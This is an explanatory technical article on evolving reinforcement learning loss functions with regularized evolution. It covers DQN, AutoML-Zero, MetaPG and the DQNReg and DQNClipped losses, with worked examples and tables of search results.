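# Evolutionary Search for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and What It Implies for Automated AI Research

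## What does it mean to search for a reinforcement learning algorithm?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm is the procedure that turns the agent's experience into better behaviour. Researchers have mostly invented these algorithms by hand, but an algorithm is a program, so a computer can search for one by generating many variants, training agents with each, and keeping the variants whose agents learn best. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) ran such a search at Google over variants of a standard algorithm.

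Such searches interest people who study automated AI research, in which AI systems choose research questions, design and run experiments, and judge the results. The searches are an early case of a machine improving the method by which machines learn. Their designers write down which programs the computer may try, which tests it runs and which score it optimizes, so an outsider can see how much of the work the machine did and how much people did beforehand.

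### Agents, rewards and Q-values

An agent acts in an environment, which is the task it has to learn. At each step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment responds with a numerical reward and a new state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return.

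*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, includes an example small enough to work by hand. An agent moves up or down a column of five cells, one cell at a time. It starts in one of the three middle cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from the top, and the episode ends when it reaches the top or bottom cell. Stepping into the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The best policy is to move down.

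The return alone gives the agent only a weak reason to do so. An agent that dithers between cells 2 and 3 for fifty steps before it reaches the bottom also collects 1. Most algorithms therefore use a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times its size, the one after that γ² times, and so on. A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking a given action in a given state and choosing well from then on. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-values in the column are these:

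| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Going down from cell 3 earns the reward immediately. From cell 2 the reward is one step further away, so it is worth 0.9, and from cell 1 it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent with this table has a policy, since it can take whichever action has the larger number. The table also shows why γ should be chosen carefully. At γ = 0 every entry except "down from cell 3" falls to zero, so an agent in cell 1 can't tell which action is better. At γ = 1 both moves from cell 2 are worth 1, because either can still lead to the goal, and the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter route.

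The agent does not start with the right table. In Q-learning, the classic method, it starts with arbitrary entries and corrects one after every step. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s'. It then computes a target for Q(s, a):

Y = r + γ max Q_targ(s', a')

The maximum is over the actions a' that the agent could take next. Q_targ denotes the Q-values used in the target, which in a small table are the agent's current entries. If s' ends the episode, the second term drops out and Y = r. The target therefore combines new evidence, the reward, with the agent's existing estimate of later rewards.

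Suppose the agent moves down from cell 2. Its current entry for that move is 0.5, and its entries for cell 3 are 0.6 for up and 1 for down. The move earns no reward, so Y = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is 0.4 above the current entry. With a step size of one half, the agent closes half the gap, and the entry becomes 0.7. In the overview's own worked example, the step size is 1 and all entries start at zero. The first episode that reaches the bottom sets only the entry for cell 3. The second passes 0.9 back to cell 2, and the third passes 0.81 back to cell 1, so the reward affects one more cell with each episode. The agent must sometimes pick a random action, or it would never learn the value of moves whose early estimates happened to be low.

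### DQN and why it overestimates

A table is no use when the states are too many to list, as with the screens of a video game. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) put a neural network in its place, which learned to play Atari games from raw pixels. The algorithm goes by the name DQN, for deep Q-network. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce some quantity, the loss function, and DQN's loss function is the squared gap between the prediction and the target:

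L = (Q(s, a) − Y)²

For the move from cell 2 above, L = (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16. The computer repeatedly calculates how small changes to each parameter would affect the loss (the gradient) and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it.

DQN adds a replay buffer and a target network to this. The replay buffer stores past steps, each recorded as state, action, reward and next state. Training draws random batches from the buffer, so the agent can learn from each step many times, and a batch does not consist of near-identical moments from the same stretch of play. The target network is a second copy of the Q-network that supplies Q_targ. The algorithm copies the main network's parameters into it only at intervals (every 100 steps in most of the experiments by Co-Reyes and colleagues). When computing gradients, the algorithm treats Y as a fixed number and adjusts only Q(s, a). Without the frozen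 copy, each correction to the network would also move the target, and training could become unstable.

Neither device removes the bias that the max introduces into the target. Imagine three actions that are all truly worth 1, and a network that rates them 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The ratings are right on average, but their maximum is 1.2 because the max selects the largest overestimate. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a general version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. If m actions have equal true values, and the estimates are correct on average but not individually, then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. This holds whether the errors come from noise, too little data or a network that is too rigid. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the expected excess is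 (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is a third with two actions and about 0.82 with ten.

If every value were overestimated by the same amount, the ranking of actions would stay the same and no harm would be done. In practice the error varies from state to state, and because each target contains the estimate for the next state, errors spread backwards just as the reward did in the column of cells. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's predictions on Atari games with the discounted reward that the finished agents actually collected. The predictions ended up consistently too high, sometimes vastly so, and in the two games with the most extreme errors, the agents' scores dropped when the overestimation set in. To reduce the problem, they proposed Double DQN, which uses the main network to pick the next action and the target network to value it, so that an overestimate in one network does less damage.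 *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that this removes only part of the bias. DQN therefore had a known flaw for a search to find, and DQNReg, one of the loss functions that came out of the 2021 search, works by holding Q-values down.

DQN gets its policy from Q-values, whereas policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's own parameters to raise the expected return. Actor-critic methods pair such a policy (the actor) with a learned estimate of value (the critic) that makes the adjustments less noisy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the best-known example, PPO, which removes the incentive to change the policy very far in a single update. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a policy and Q-values together. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) name it in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* as a likely strong baseline for continuous control, where an action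 is a quantity such as a force.

### Policies, settings and algorithms

"Learning" can mean three things here. A computer can learn a policy, such as "go down". It can learn good settings for an algorithm, called hyperparameters, such as the discount factor, the step size and how often to act at random. Or it can learn the algorithm itself, which here means the formula for Y, the squared gap and whatever else turns experience into changes to the agent. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that takes in the data an agent has gathered and outputs a policy. Under this definition, ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy, while meta-reinforcement learning searches for the function or part of it.

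The line between settings and algorithm is blurry, and writers draw it differently. Parker-Holder and colleagues use one symbol for everything a designer might leave open, from a single hyperparameter to a whole algorithm, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes learning to learn as the tuning of hyperparameters. Asking which of the two changed is still useful for any result. Finding a better step size tunes a known method, whereas replacing the max in the target with something else alters the method.

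The difference also affects what carries over to a new task. A policy for the column of cells is useless in an Atari game, which has different inputs and actions. A loss function that refers only to states, actions, rewards and Q-values can train a new agent on either task. Co-Reyes and Miao (2021), in a Google blog post also titled *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call this algorithmic generalization, to distinguish it from the usual question of whether one trained policy works on new tasks. Their search changed only the loss function and kept the human-designed replay buffer, target network and exploration method.

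### The inner loop and the outer loop

A search for an algorithm consists of one learning process inside another. The inner loop trains one agent with one candidate algorithm. The outer loop searches over the candidates. In the 2021 search, the inner loop begins with an untrained Q-network and an empty replay buffer. At each step the agent acts, usually on its highest Q-value and sometimes at random. It stores what happened, and the computer adjusts the network to reduce the candidate's loss. After a set number of episodes the inner loop hands back a score, and the agent has served its purpose. The outer loop is after the loss function L with the highest total score across the training environments E:

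L* = arg max over L of Σ_E Eval(L, E)

Eval(L, E) is the score from one complete inner loop, so evaluating one candidate requires a full training run in every environment. Beck and colleagues count this need for data as one of two drawbacks of the approach. The other is that the outer loop fits the algorithm to the training environments, so it may work less well elsewhere. Researchers therefore test the algorithms they find on held-out environments, which the search did not use.

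The score that Co-Reyes and colleagues used is the normalized average training return:

(1/M) Σ (R_m − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), with the sum running over m = 1, …, M

M is the number of training episodes and R_m is the return in episode m. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns possible in that environment, which the designers have to know in advance. The subtraction and division put every episode's return on a scale from 0 to 1. Without them, an environment that gives hundreds of points would count far more than one that gives a single point for finishing.

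The average covers all of training, including the early episodes, so faster learning raises the score. Suppose that in a run of 400 episodes, one algorithm earns nothing for the first 100 episodes and the maximum from then on, while another earns nothing for the first 300 and then the maximum. Their scores are 0.75 and 0.25, even though both end with a perfect policy. The scores would be equal if only the final return counted, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that searches often define the score that way. Co-Reyes and colleagues chose the average because it also takes account of how much experience an agent needs.

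The length of the inner loop affects which algorithm wins. Over 400 episodes, an algorithm that jumps to 80% of the maximum in its first episode and never improves would score 0.8 and beat one that scores zero until it reaches the maximum at episode 100. Over 4,000 episodes, the second algorithm would win by 0.975 to 0.8. People choose this length before the search begins, so they decide in advance how much early speed should count relative to final performance. The score is also noisy. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning even a perfect training setup will occasionally fail outright.

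### Evolution as the outer loop

Gradients can train the agent, but they help little in choosing among symbolic programs, because there is no small step from "take the maximum" to "take the average". An evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, called its fitness. The candidates it holds at any moment are its population. Selection chooses which members go forward, favoring those with high fitness, and mutation changes a member at random. Many evolutionary algorithms also use crossover, which Goldie and colleagues describe for programs as swapping pieces between two members. Co-Reyes and colleagues relied on mutation, using a method called regularized evolution that copies and alters the best of a random sample and always removes the oldest member of the population.

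Suppose the population contains DQN's loss function, and a mutation replaces the max in the target with an average over the next actions. The new program is still a valid algorithm, but it values the next state as if the agent were about to act at random. In the column of cells, this would make every position look worse than it is. The outer loop trains agents with the new loss and records its fitness. If the agents learn badly, the search will seldom choose this variant as a parent, and its line dies out. Neither mutation nor selection uses any theory of why one loss function works better than another.

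People supply whatever theory the search uses before it begins. Beck and colleagues observe that learning an algorithm shifts human effort from designing the algorithm to building the training environments and deciding which parts of the algorithm can change. In the 2021 search, people also chose the mathematical operations that mutations could use, which limited what the search could return. Those operations described loss functions for agents that learn Q-values and choose from a finite list of actions, so the search could not have found PPO, however long it ran.

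## How does regularized evolution mutate and select algorithms?

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) introduced regularized evolution to search for neural network architectures, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections, for image recognition. The method modifies tournament selection, an older method that also copies and alters the best member of a random sample (the tournament). Each time a new member joins, another has to leave to keep the population from growing. Tournament selection often removes the worst member of the sample, while regularized evolution removes the oldest member of the whole population, however good its score.

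### Why remove the oldest member?

Removing an architecture from the population only stops it from having more offspring. The computer records every architecture it scores and returns the best one at the end, even if that one has been removed.

Regularized evolution removes the oldest member of the population rather than the worst because scores depend partly on luck. The same architecture scores differently from one training run to the next. Suppose architecture A averages 80% accuracy and architecture B averages 82%, but A scored 84% on its one training run. If the search removed only the worst members, A could stay for the whole search and keep beating B in tournaments. When the search removes the oldest instead, A is gone after as many cycles as the population has members. Its design then survives only through its descendants, each of which is trained from scratch. Most of them will score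 near 80% and lose to B's descendants, so a design lasts only if it scores well repeatedly.

Real and colleagues offered this explanation as speculation and tested it in two ways. In small experiments on five combinations of dataset and search space, removing the oldest gave significantly higher accuracy than the other rule in all but one, which had extremely short runs. They also built a toy problem in which noise was the only difficulty. Each candidate was a string of zeros and ones, and its score was the share of zeros plus a small random error. The two rules did about equally well on short strings, but removing the oldest did better on longer ones. This makes the explanation plausible, though the toy problem can't show that luck held back the other rule in the image experiments.

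The main search trained 20,000 architectures on 450 graphics processors in about a week. The best one, once enlarged, set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Mutations could only rewire or swap standard layers that people had chosen, within a fixed outer structure.

### AutoML-Zero and the cost of a general search space

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of those pieces. It used regularized evolution to search for complete learning algorithms built from 65 mathematical operations at about high-school level. Each program had a Setup part that set the initial values, a Predict part that guessed an example's label, and a Learn part that adjusted the stored numbers using the correct label. In the main experiments, all three parts began empty. A mutation inserted or removed an instruction, rewrote a whole part at random, or changed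 one input, output or constant of an instruction.

Good programs are very rare in such a space. Real and colleagues generated random programs for linear regression, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. About one in 10 million beat a hand-designed reference, even though the team had fixed the program's length and removed every unnecessary operation. Evolution found such programs five times as often as random generation did, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

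The team then generated data using small neural networks with random weights, to see whether evolution could find a way to learn those networks. With only one network to imitate, the evolved program contained that network's weights as constants. With 100 different networks, constants no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a layered network. The team made the discovery easier in this experiment by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs.

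The main experiment allowed many more operations. The task was to tell apart pairs of categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a two-layer neural network on pairs not used in the search. The best one reached 84.06% accuracy on the original images, against 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression, a simple linear method. The team used as much computing power to tune these two baselines as to find and tune the evolved algorithm, so poor tuning of the baselines doesn't explain the gain. Still, a two-layer network was a weak baseline in 2020. The search language could not express convolution or batch normalization, which were crucial to the best image models of the time, and a deeper network would have had to evolve one layer at a time.

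The evolved programs were also hard to read and reuse. For example, a program might use the square of a stored vector as its step size only because that value happened to suit the training tasks, and the value could be wrong for a new task. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants.

AutoML-Zero could search a space with so few good programs because its tests were tiny. One processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 algorithms per second. Testing a single reinforcement learning algorithm can take an hour or more, so the 2021 search used larger building blocks, such as ready-made neural networks, and left more of the algorithm fixed.

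### A loss function as a graph

Co-Reyes and colleagues represented each candidate loss function as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Input nodes hold constants such as γ and the state, action, reward and next state from one step. Parameter nodes hold the weights of neural networks. Operation nodes compute an output from the nodes that point to them, and the last one gives the loss. A graph can have at most 20 operation nodes, drawn from a list of 26 operations. These include arithmetic, logarithms, random numbers, taking the largest or average entry of a list, and applying a neural network to a state.

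DQN's loss function needs seven operations. The table uses the earlier column-of-cells example, in which the agent moves down from cell 2 and gets no reward. The Q-network's value for that move is 0.5, and we assume its value for moving up is 0.3.

| Node | Operation | Inputs | Output | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply the Q-network | state | list | 0.3, 0.5 |
| 2 | Select an entry | node 1, action | number | 0.5 |
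| 3 | Apply the target network | next state | list | 0.6, 1 |
| 4 | Largest entry | node 3 | number | 1 |
| 5 | Multiply | γ, node 4 | number | 0.9 |
| 6 | Add | reward, node 5 | number | 0.9 |
| 7 | Squared distance | node 2, node 6 | number | 0.16 |

Every value has a type (state, action, number, vector, list or probability), and each operation accepts only certain types. This rules out many meaningless programs and keeps every graph usable in any environment with a finite list of actions.

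A mutation picks one operation node and replaces it with a random operation, whose inputs it draws at random from those available. Suppose it changes node 6 from "add" to "take the larger". Both operations take two numbers and return one, so the mutation is legal. The target becomes

Y = max(r, γ max Q_targ(s', a'))

In the column of cells, this makes no difference as long as the Q-values are not negative. The only reward comes at the final step, when there is no future value to add, so the larger term always equals the sum. But in CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Under the mutated loss, every target settles at 1, whether or not the pole is about to fall, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. The fitness of this legal mutation therefore depends on which environments people chose.

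Changing node 4 from "largest entry" to "position of the largest entry" would be an illegal mutation, because node 4 would then output an action, which node 5 can't multiply by γ.

### One cycle of the search

The 2021 search started with a population of 300 programs, either random or built around a starting algorithm such as DQN. It then repeated this cycle:

1. Draw a tournament of 25 programs at random from the population.
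2. Copy the program with the highest score.
3. Replace one operation node in the copy. This happens with probability 0.95, and otherwise the computer generates a completely new random program.
4. Check that the new program outputs a single number and that training could change that number.
5. Run the program on 10 sets of random inputs and compare the outputs with those of earlier programs. If they match, reuse the old score and go to step 8.
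6. Train an agent on CartPole, and stop there if the score is too low.
7. Train agents in the other environments and add up the scores.
8. Add the program to the population and remove the oldest member.

The computer can start a new cycle before the previous one finishes. Each processor gets a new program to test as soon as it is free, so programs that fail quickly don't hold up the rest.

### What the checks save

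The check in step 4 takes almost no compute. It looks for a path in the graph from the Q-network's weights to the loss. If a mutation makes node 7 compare node 6 with the reward instead of with node 2, the output is still a number, but it no longer depends on those weights, because the target network counts as fixed. Training then has nothing to adjust. The test is crude, because a program whose only path runs through "position of the largest entry" would pass. A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change that position, so the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing. A later step would have to reject such a program.

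Step 5 looks for programs that are written differently but compute the same thing, such as "reward plus node 5" and "node 5 plus reward". The computer turns a program's outputs on the 10 random inputs into a short code, called a hash, and looks it up in a record of earlier programs. Random inputs can reveal differences between programs that don't show up in a particular environment. For example, they include many different rewards, so they would distinguish the "take the larger" mutation from DQN, even though the column of cells can't.

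A program that behaves like its parent still joins the population, because later mutations may turn it into a new algorithm. Double DQN, for example, could arise this way. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Garau Luis, 2020) draws it in the 2021 search language. It needs two more nodes than DQN, one to apply the main network to the next state and one to find the position of the largest entry. Node 4 must then select that entry from the target network's list. A single mutation can't make all three changes. But the first two can happen in spare nodes that don't affect the loss, so the program keeps behaving like its parent until a later mutation connects them.

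The same thing happens in searches for optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Chen, Liang and colleagues used regularized evolution to find the optimizer Lion in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Towards the end of their searches, about 70% of the statements in the programs had no effect on the output. They kept these statements during the search as steps towards larger changes, then removed them to make the programs readable.

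Reusing scores weakens the protection against luck. Removing the oldest member provides that protection because a design has to score well again each time it passes to a descendant. In the 2021 search, a duplicate inherits the old score without new training, so a lucky score can stay in the population after the program that first received it is removed. Only a descendant that computes something different is evaluated again. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023) lists noisy scores among the conditions that break the guarantees of this kind of duplicate check, along with different programs that have the same hash and searches spread over many machines.

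CartPole, in step 6, is the hurdle. Bad algorithms use especially little compute on it, because an episode ends when the pole falls and the number of episodes is fixed at 400. If the pole falls after 10 steps each time, the whole test takes 4,000 steps, compared with 80,000 if every episode lasts the full 200. To pass, an algorithm needs a normalized average return above 0.6, which favors fast learners. An algorithm that earned nothing for 170 episodes and the maximum from then on would score 0.575 and never reach the other environments, even if it would have done best there. AutoML-Zero instead used a moving hurdle, set at the 75th percentile of the population's scores, so it always saved about three quarters of the compute.

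Accounts differ on what score a program gets if it fails the CartPole hurdle. In the 2021 blog post by Co-Reyes and colleagues, it gets zero, which leaves it almost no chance of becoming a parent. In a follow-up, *Guided Evolution with Binary Discriminators for ML Program Search* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2024), it keeps its CartPole score, while a program that passes gets its average over three environments. Taken literally, a program with 0.59 on CartPole could outrank one that passed the hurdle and then did badly elsewhere.

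With the duplicate check and the hurdle, most proposed programs don't need full training. Late in the 2021 search, about 70 of every 100 proposed programs were duplicates. The hurdle stopped about 40% of the remaining 30, or 12 programs, which left 18 for full training. Duplicates become more common as a search goes on, so the duplicate check saves less computation at the start. In the search for Lion, the share of duplicates rose to about 89%. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them.

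### How strongly does selection favor the best?

Each tournament draws 25 of the 300 programs in the population, so a given program has a 1 in 12 chance of entering. It stays in the population for 300 cycles, so it enters about 25 tournaments. The best program wins all of them and has about 24 offspring, because one cycle in 20 generates a random program instead of an offspring.

The number of tournaments a program can expect to win falls quickly with rank. If the ranking stayed fixed and there were no ties, the tenth-best program would win about 12 tournaments in its lifetime, and the fiftieth about 0.3. A program in the middle of the ranking would have less than one chance in a million of winning any, because all 24 of its opponents would have to come from the lower half. In practice, ranks change as new programs arrive, but nearly all parents still come from a small group at the top. No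 program stays in that group permanently, because old programs are constantly removed.

A member enters each tournament with probability T/P, where T is the tournament size and P is the population size, and it lives for P cycles. P cancels out, so the best member has about T offspring on average. Larger tournaments therefore make the search concentrate more on the current best algorithms. The search that found Lion used tournaments of two, so its best program would have only about two offspring before it was removed.

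| Search | Looking for | Population | Tournament | Hardware and time | Programs or networks evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues | image networks | 100 | 25 | 450 GPUs, 7 days | 20,000 |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | reinforcement learning losses | 300 | 25 | 300 CPUs, 3 days | about 20,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | optimizers | 1,000 | 2 | 100 TPU chips, 3 days | 20,000–30,000 |

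The image team tried five combinations of population and tournament size before choosing 100 and 25. Co-Reyes and colleagues based their population of 300 and tournament size of 25 on these settings, so it is unclear whether their values suit reinforcement learning, where scores may be noisier.

Their 300 processors ran for about 72 hours, or 21,600 processor-hours, which is a little more than an hour for each of the 20,000 programs. One AutoML-Zero core could test between 7 and 36 million algorithms in an hour. Goldie and colleagues left this kind of search out of their 2025 comparison of methods, partly because of the compute needed to simulate environments. They also point out that graphics processors work best when they do the same calculation many times in parallel, but here every candidate is a different calculation.

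One way to reduce the compute needed is to predict which mutations will fail. In the 2024 follow-up, Co-Reyes and colleagues trained a neural network during the search to predict which of two graphs would score higher. The search kept drawing new parents and mutations until the network predicted that the child would outscore its parent, or until it reached a maximum number of attempts, and only then trained agents with the child. This method reached the same fitness on reinforcement learning losses with a quarter of the compute.

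Even an imperfect predictor helps. Suppose one mutation in 100 is an improvement and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 mutations, it accepts 9 of the 10 improvements and 99 of the 990 others, so about one accepted mutation in 12 is an improvement, up from one in 100. On a problem of recovering mathematical formulas, the real predictor was over 95% accurate overall but recognized only 43% of the improvements, so its main use was to rule out bad mutations.

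### MetaPG: several goals at once

Garau Luis identified what the 2021 search language needed to express policy-gradient and actor-critic methods, including an end-of-episode signal, a network that takes both a state and an action, and an operation that limits a number to a given range. With these additions he could represent PPO and SAC as graphs, but he did not run a search on them.

*Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (Garau-Luis, Miao and colleagues, 2022) used a method called MetaPG to evolve actor-critic algorithms. Each candidate was a graph containing a loss for the actor and a loss for the critic. The starting algorithm, SAC, took 33 nodes, and the limit was 60 or 80 depending on the environment. By the paper's estimate, about 10^286 graphs are possible with 60 nodes, though many are invalid. A mutation could replace up to 16 nodes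 at once or change a single connection.

MetaPG gave each candidate two scores. Performance was the return in the environment where the agent had trained. Generalizability was the return in altered versions of it, without further training. In one case, agents learned to balance a pole 1 metre long and then faced poles from 0.1 to 3 metres. The team calculated both scores with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events of a training run, and subtracted the standard deviation from the mean:

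score = mean − κ × standard deviation, with κ = 1

An algorithm that averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 0.84. It beats one that averages 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which scores 0.82.

With two scores, there may be no single best candidate. MetaPG used an existing method, NSGA-II, which favors candidates that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The unbeaten candidates form the Pareto front, which runs from the best performer to the best generalizer.

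This meant giving up removal by age, since a good candidate could now stay indefinitely. MetaPG dealt with luck more directly, by testing each candidate with 10 random seeds (four in the environments that needed the most compute) and rescoring the whole population with new seeds after the search.

It also improved the duplicate check by comparing gradients instead of outputs. Adding a constant to a loss, or a term that depends only on the target network, which the algorithm treats as fixed, changes the output but not the gradient, so it has no effect on training. The 2021 check counted such variants as different programs, so four of the top five programs in one of those searches were equivalent for training, with scores from 3.902 to 3.907.

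The search was expensive, at 1,000 processors for 10 days per experiment in the simpler environments. That is about 11 times the processor time of the 2021 search. On a version of CartPole with continuous forces, the results were these:

| Algorithm | Performance score | Generalizability score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC as the search started | 0.836 | 0.460 |
| SAC tuned for performance | 0.864 | 0.312 |
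| SAC tuned for generalizability | 0.833 | 0.478 |
| Best performer | 0.868 | 0.459 |
| Best generalizer | 0.756 | 0.551 |
| A compromise between the two | 0.852 | 0.514 |

Garau-Luis and colleagues summarize their results as gains of 4% in performance and 20% in generalizability over SAC, with up to 67% less variation between random seeds. The 4% and 20% gains come from different algorithms. The best generalizer performed worse than SAC in the original environment, and a compromise between the two algorithms gained 2% in performance and 12% in generalizability. When SAC was tuned for performance, the best performer's lead shrank to 0.004. The generalizability gain shrank less, to 15% over SAC tuned for generalizability.

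The best generalizer's critic loss unexpectedly takes the arctangent of the squared error, which flattens out as the error grows. Compared with the gradient of the squared error alone, the new gradient is almost the same when the error is 0.1 but 82 times smaller when the error is 3, so large errors no longer cause large changes to the network. The team thinks this works like stopping training early, which keeps the agent from fitting the training environment too closely. Since every agent trained for a fixed number of episodes, the benefit may depend partly on that number.

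An algorithm evolved on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, beat tuned SAC on that robot by 15% in performance and 10% in generalizability. An algorithm evolved on a simulated humanoid did worse than tuned SAC on Ant, by 17% in performance and 13% in generalizability. The humanoid search covered only a quarter as many candidates because training took longer, and the team expected a longer search to do better.

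## Which algorithms did the search find, and why do they work?

One of the algorithms that the 2021 search found was one that people already had. Co-Reyes and colleagues started the search from random programs with two training environments, CartPole and LunarLander, in which the agent fires thrusters to land a craft on a pad. The search arrived at DQN's own loss:

L = (Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q_targ(s', a')))²

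Researchers call this the temporal-difference loss, because it corrects an estimate using the agent's estimate one step later. When CartPole was the only training environment, the search returned almost the same formula, but without the discount factor:

L = (Q(s, a) − (r + max Q_targ(s', a')))²

Each search reached the maximum score on its own training environments, so the scores did not reveal that anything was missing from the second loss. The omission doesn't matter in CartPole. With a reward of 1 per step, the undiscounted total is the number of steps left, so the action that keeps the pole up longer gets the higher value. It does matter when the agent has to reach a particular place. In the column of cells, for example, the agent had no reason to take the shorter route when γ = 1. In a task with no end and a reward at every step, the values would grow forever.

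Co-Reyes and colleagues conclude that the range of difficulty in the training environments matters for finding algorithms that generalize. Selection preserves a part of an algorithm only if agents do worse without it in at least one training environment. The loss without γ also needs only six operations, compared with seven with γ, so random mutations probably reach it sooner.

The rediscovery is a useful check that the search works, but it was fairly easy because people had already put a Q-network, a target network, "largest entry" and "squared distance" into the search language. The search still had to connect them correctly.

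### DQNReg

When the search started from DQN, it found new losses, and Co-Reyes and colleagues highlighted two of them. The simpler one, DQNReg, came from a search on CartPole and three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent finds keys, opens doors or walks to a green square. Most MiniGrid tasks give a reward of 1 for finishing within 100 steps and nothing otherwise. If δ = Q(s, a) − Y is the gap between prediction and target, the loss is

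L = δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a)

The first term pulls the prediction towards the target, and the second pushes it down with constant force. Completing the square shows where the two balance:

(Q − Y)² + 0.1Q = (Q − (Y − 0.05))² + 0.1Y − 0.0025

Training treats Y as a fixed number, so the last two terms have no effect on the gradient. The remaining term is DQN's loss with a target of Y − 0.05, which equals (r − 0.05) + γ max Q_targ(s', a'). On the final step of an episode, the target is the reward alone, so it becomes r − 0.05. DQNReg therefore makes the same changes to the network as ordinary DQN would if every reward were 0.05 lower.

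Co-Reyes and colleagues describe the extra term as a penalty on Q-values. Their published formula implies, by algebra, that anyone could reproduce DQNReg by running unmodified DQN and subtracting 0.05 from each reward before training. The match is exact only for the squared error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that modern versions of DQN usually use the Huber loss, which reacts less to large errors. With that loss, the extra term no longer amounts to a fixed change in reward.

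A penalty of 0.05 per step lowers every correct Q-value by 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 in an endless task with γ = 0.99, and by less if the episode ends. A goal ten steps away has a value of 0.91 for a DQN agent and 0.44 for a DQNReg agent.

The same algebra applies to other programs from that search. Fitness was the sum of the normalized scores in the four training environments, so the maximum was 4.

| Loss | Equivalent change to DQN | Search score |
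|---|---|---|
| δ² (DQN) | none | 2.28 |
| δ² + 0.1Q (DQNReg) | subtract 0.05 from each reward | 3.907 |
| δ² + 0.2Q | subtract 0.1 from each reward | 3.905 |
| δ² + Q | subtract 0.5 from each reward | 2.8 |
| δ² − (0.1Q − Y)² | multiply each target by 0.91 | 3.898 |

Doubling the weight on Q made almost no difference, but a weight of 1 lost most of the gain. One of the training environments, Dynamic-Obstacles, may explain why. Hitting a moving obstacle gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. With an additional penalty of 0.5 per step, an immediate crash is worth −1.5, while reaching a goal six steps away is worth about −2 (again with γ = 0.99), so the agent does better by crashing. Failing in one of the four environments would lower the total score by about one point, which is roughly how much it dropped with this loss. Co-Reyes and colleagues report only the total, so this is a guess.

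The best scores were so close to the maximum that they barely distinguished one good loss function from another. The program ranked 11,146th still scored 3.846, and DQN ranked 13,246th, so beating DQN was common on these environments.

Co-Reyes and colleagues repeated the search ten times, and four of the searches reached the top score. Two of those four found DQNReg, and the other two found losses that were harder to interpret. In their blog post, Co-Reyes and colleagues describe the results more favorably, writing that DQNReg and the other highlighted loss "consistently emerge" when the search starts from DQN.

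### DQNClipped

The other loss came from a search on LunarLander and two MiniGrid tasks, again starting from DQN. With M for the largest Q-value that the target network gives in the next state, it is

L = max(Q, δ² + Y) + max(δ, γM²)

Each maximum acts as a switch. The first selects Q when Q > δ² + Y. Subtracting Y from both sides gives δ > δ², which holds only when δ lies between 0 and 1. In that range the loss pushes Q down with a constant force of 1. Outside it, the first maximum behaves like DQN's squared error, whose force is 2δ. The second maximum adds another downward force of 1 when δ exceeds γM², and otherwise does nothing, because M comes from the frozen target network. Together they give four cases:

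| Case | When it applies | Gradient with respect to Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ between 0 and 1, and above γM² | 2 |
| 2 | δ between 0 and 1, and below γM² | 1 |
| 3 | δ outside that range, and below γM² | 2δ, as in DQN |
| 4 | δ above 1, and above γM² | 2δ + 1 |

Co-Reyes and colleagues tracked how often each case occurred during training. Apart from a small dip at the start, case 3 applied to about 95% of updates, so DQNClipped is plain DQN most of the time. Case 2 became more common early in training and then less common.

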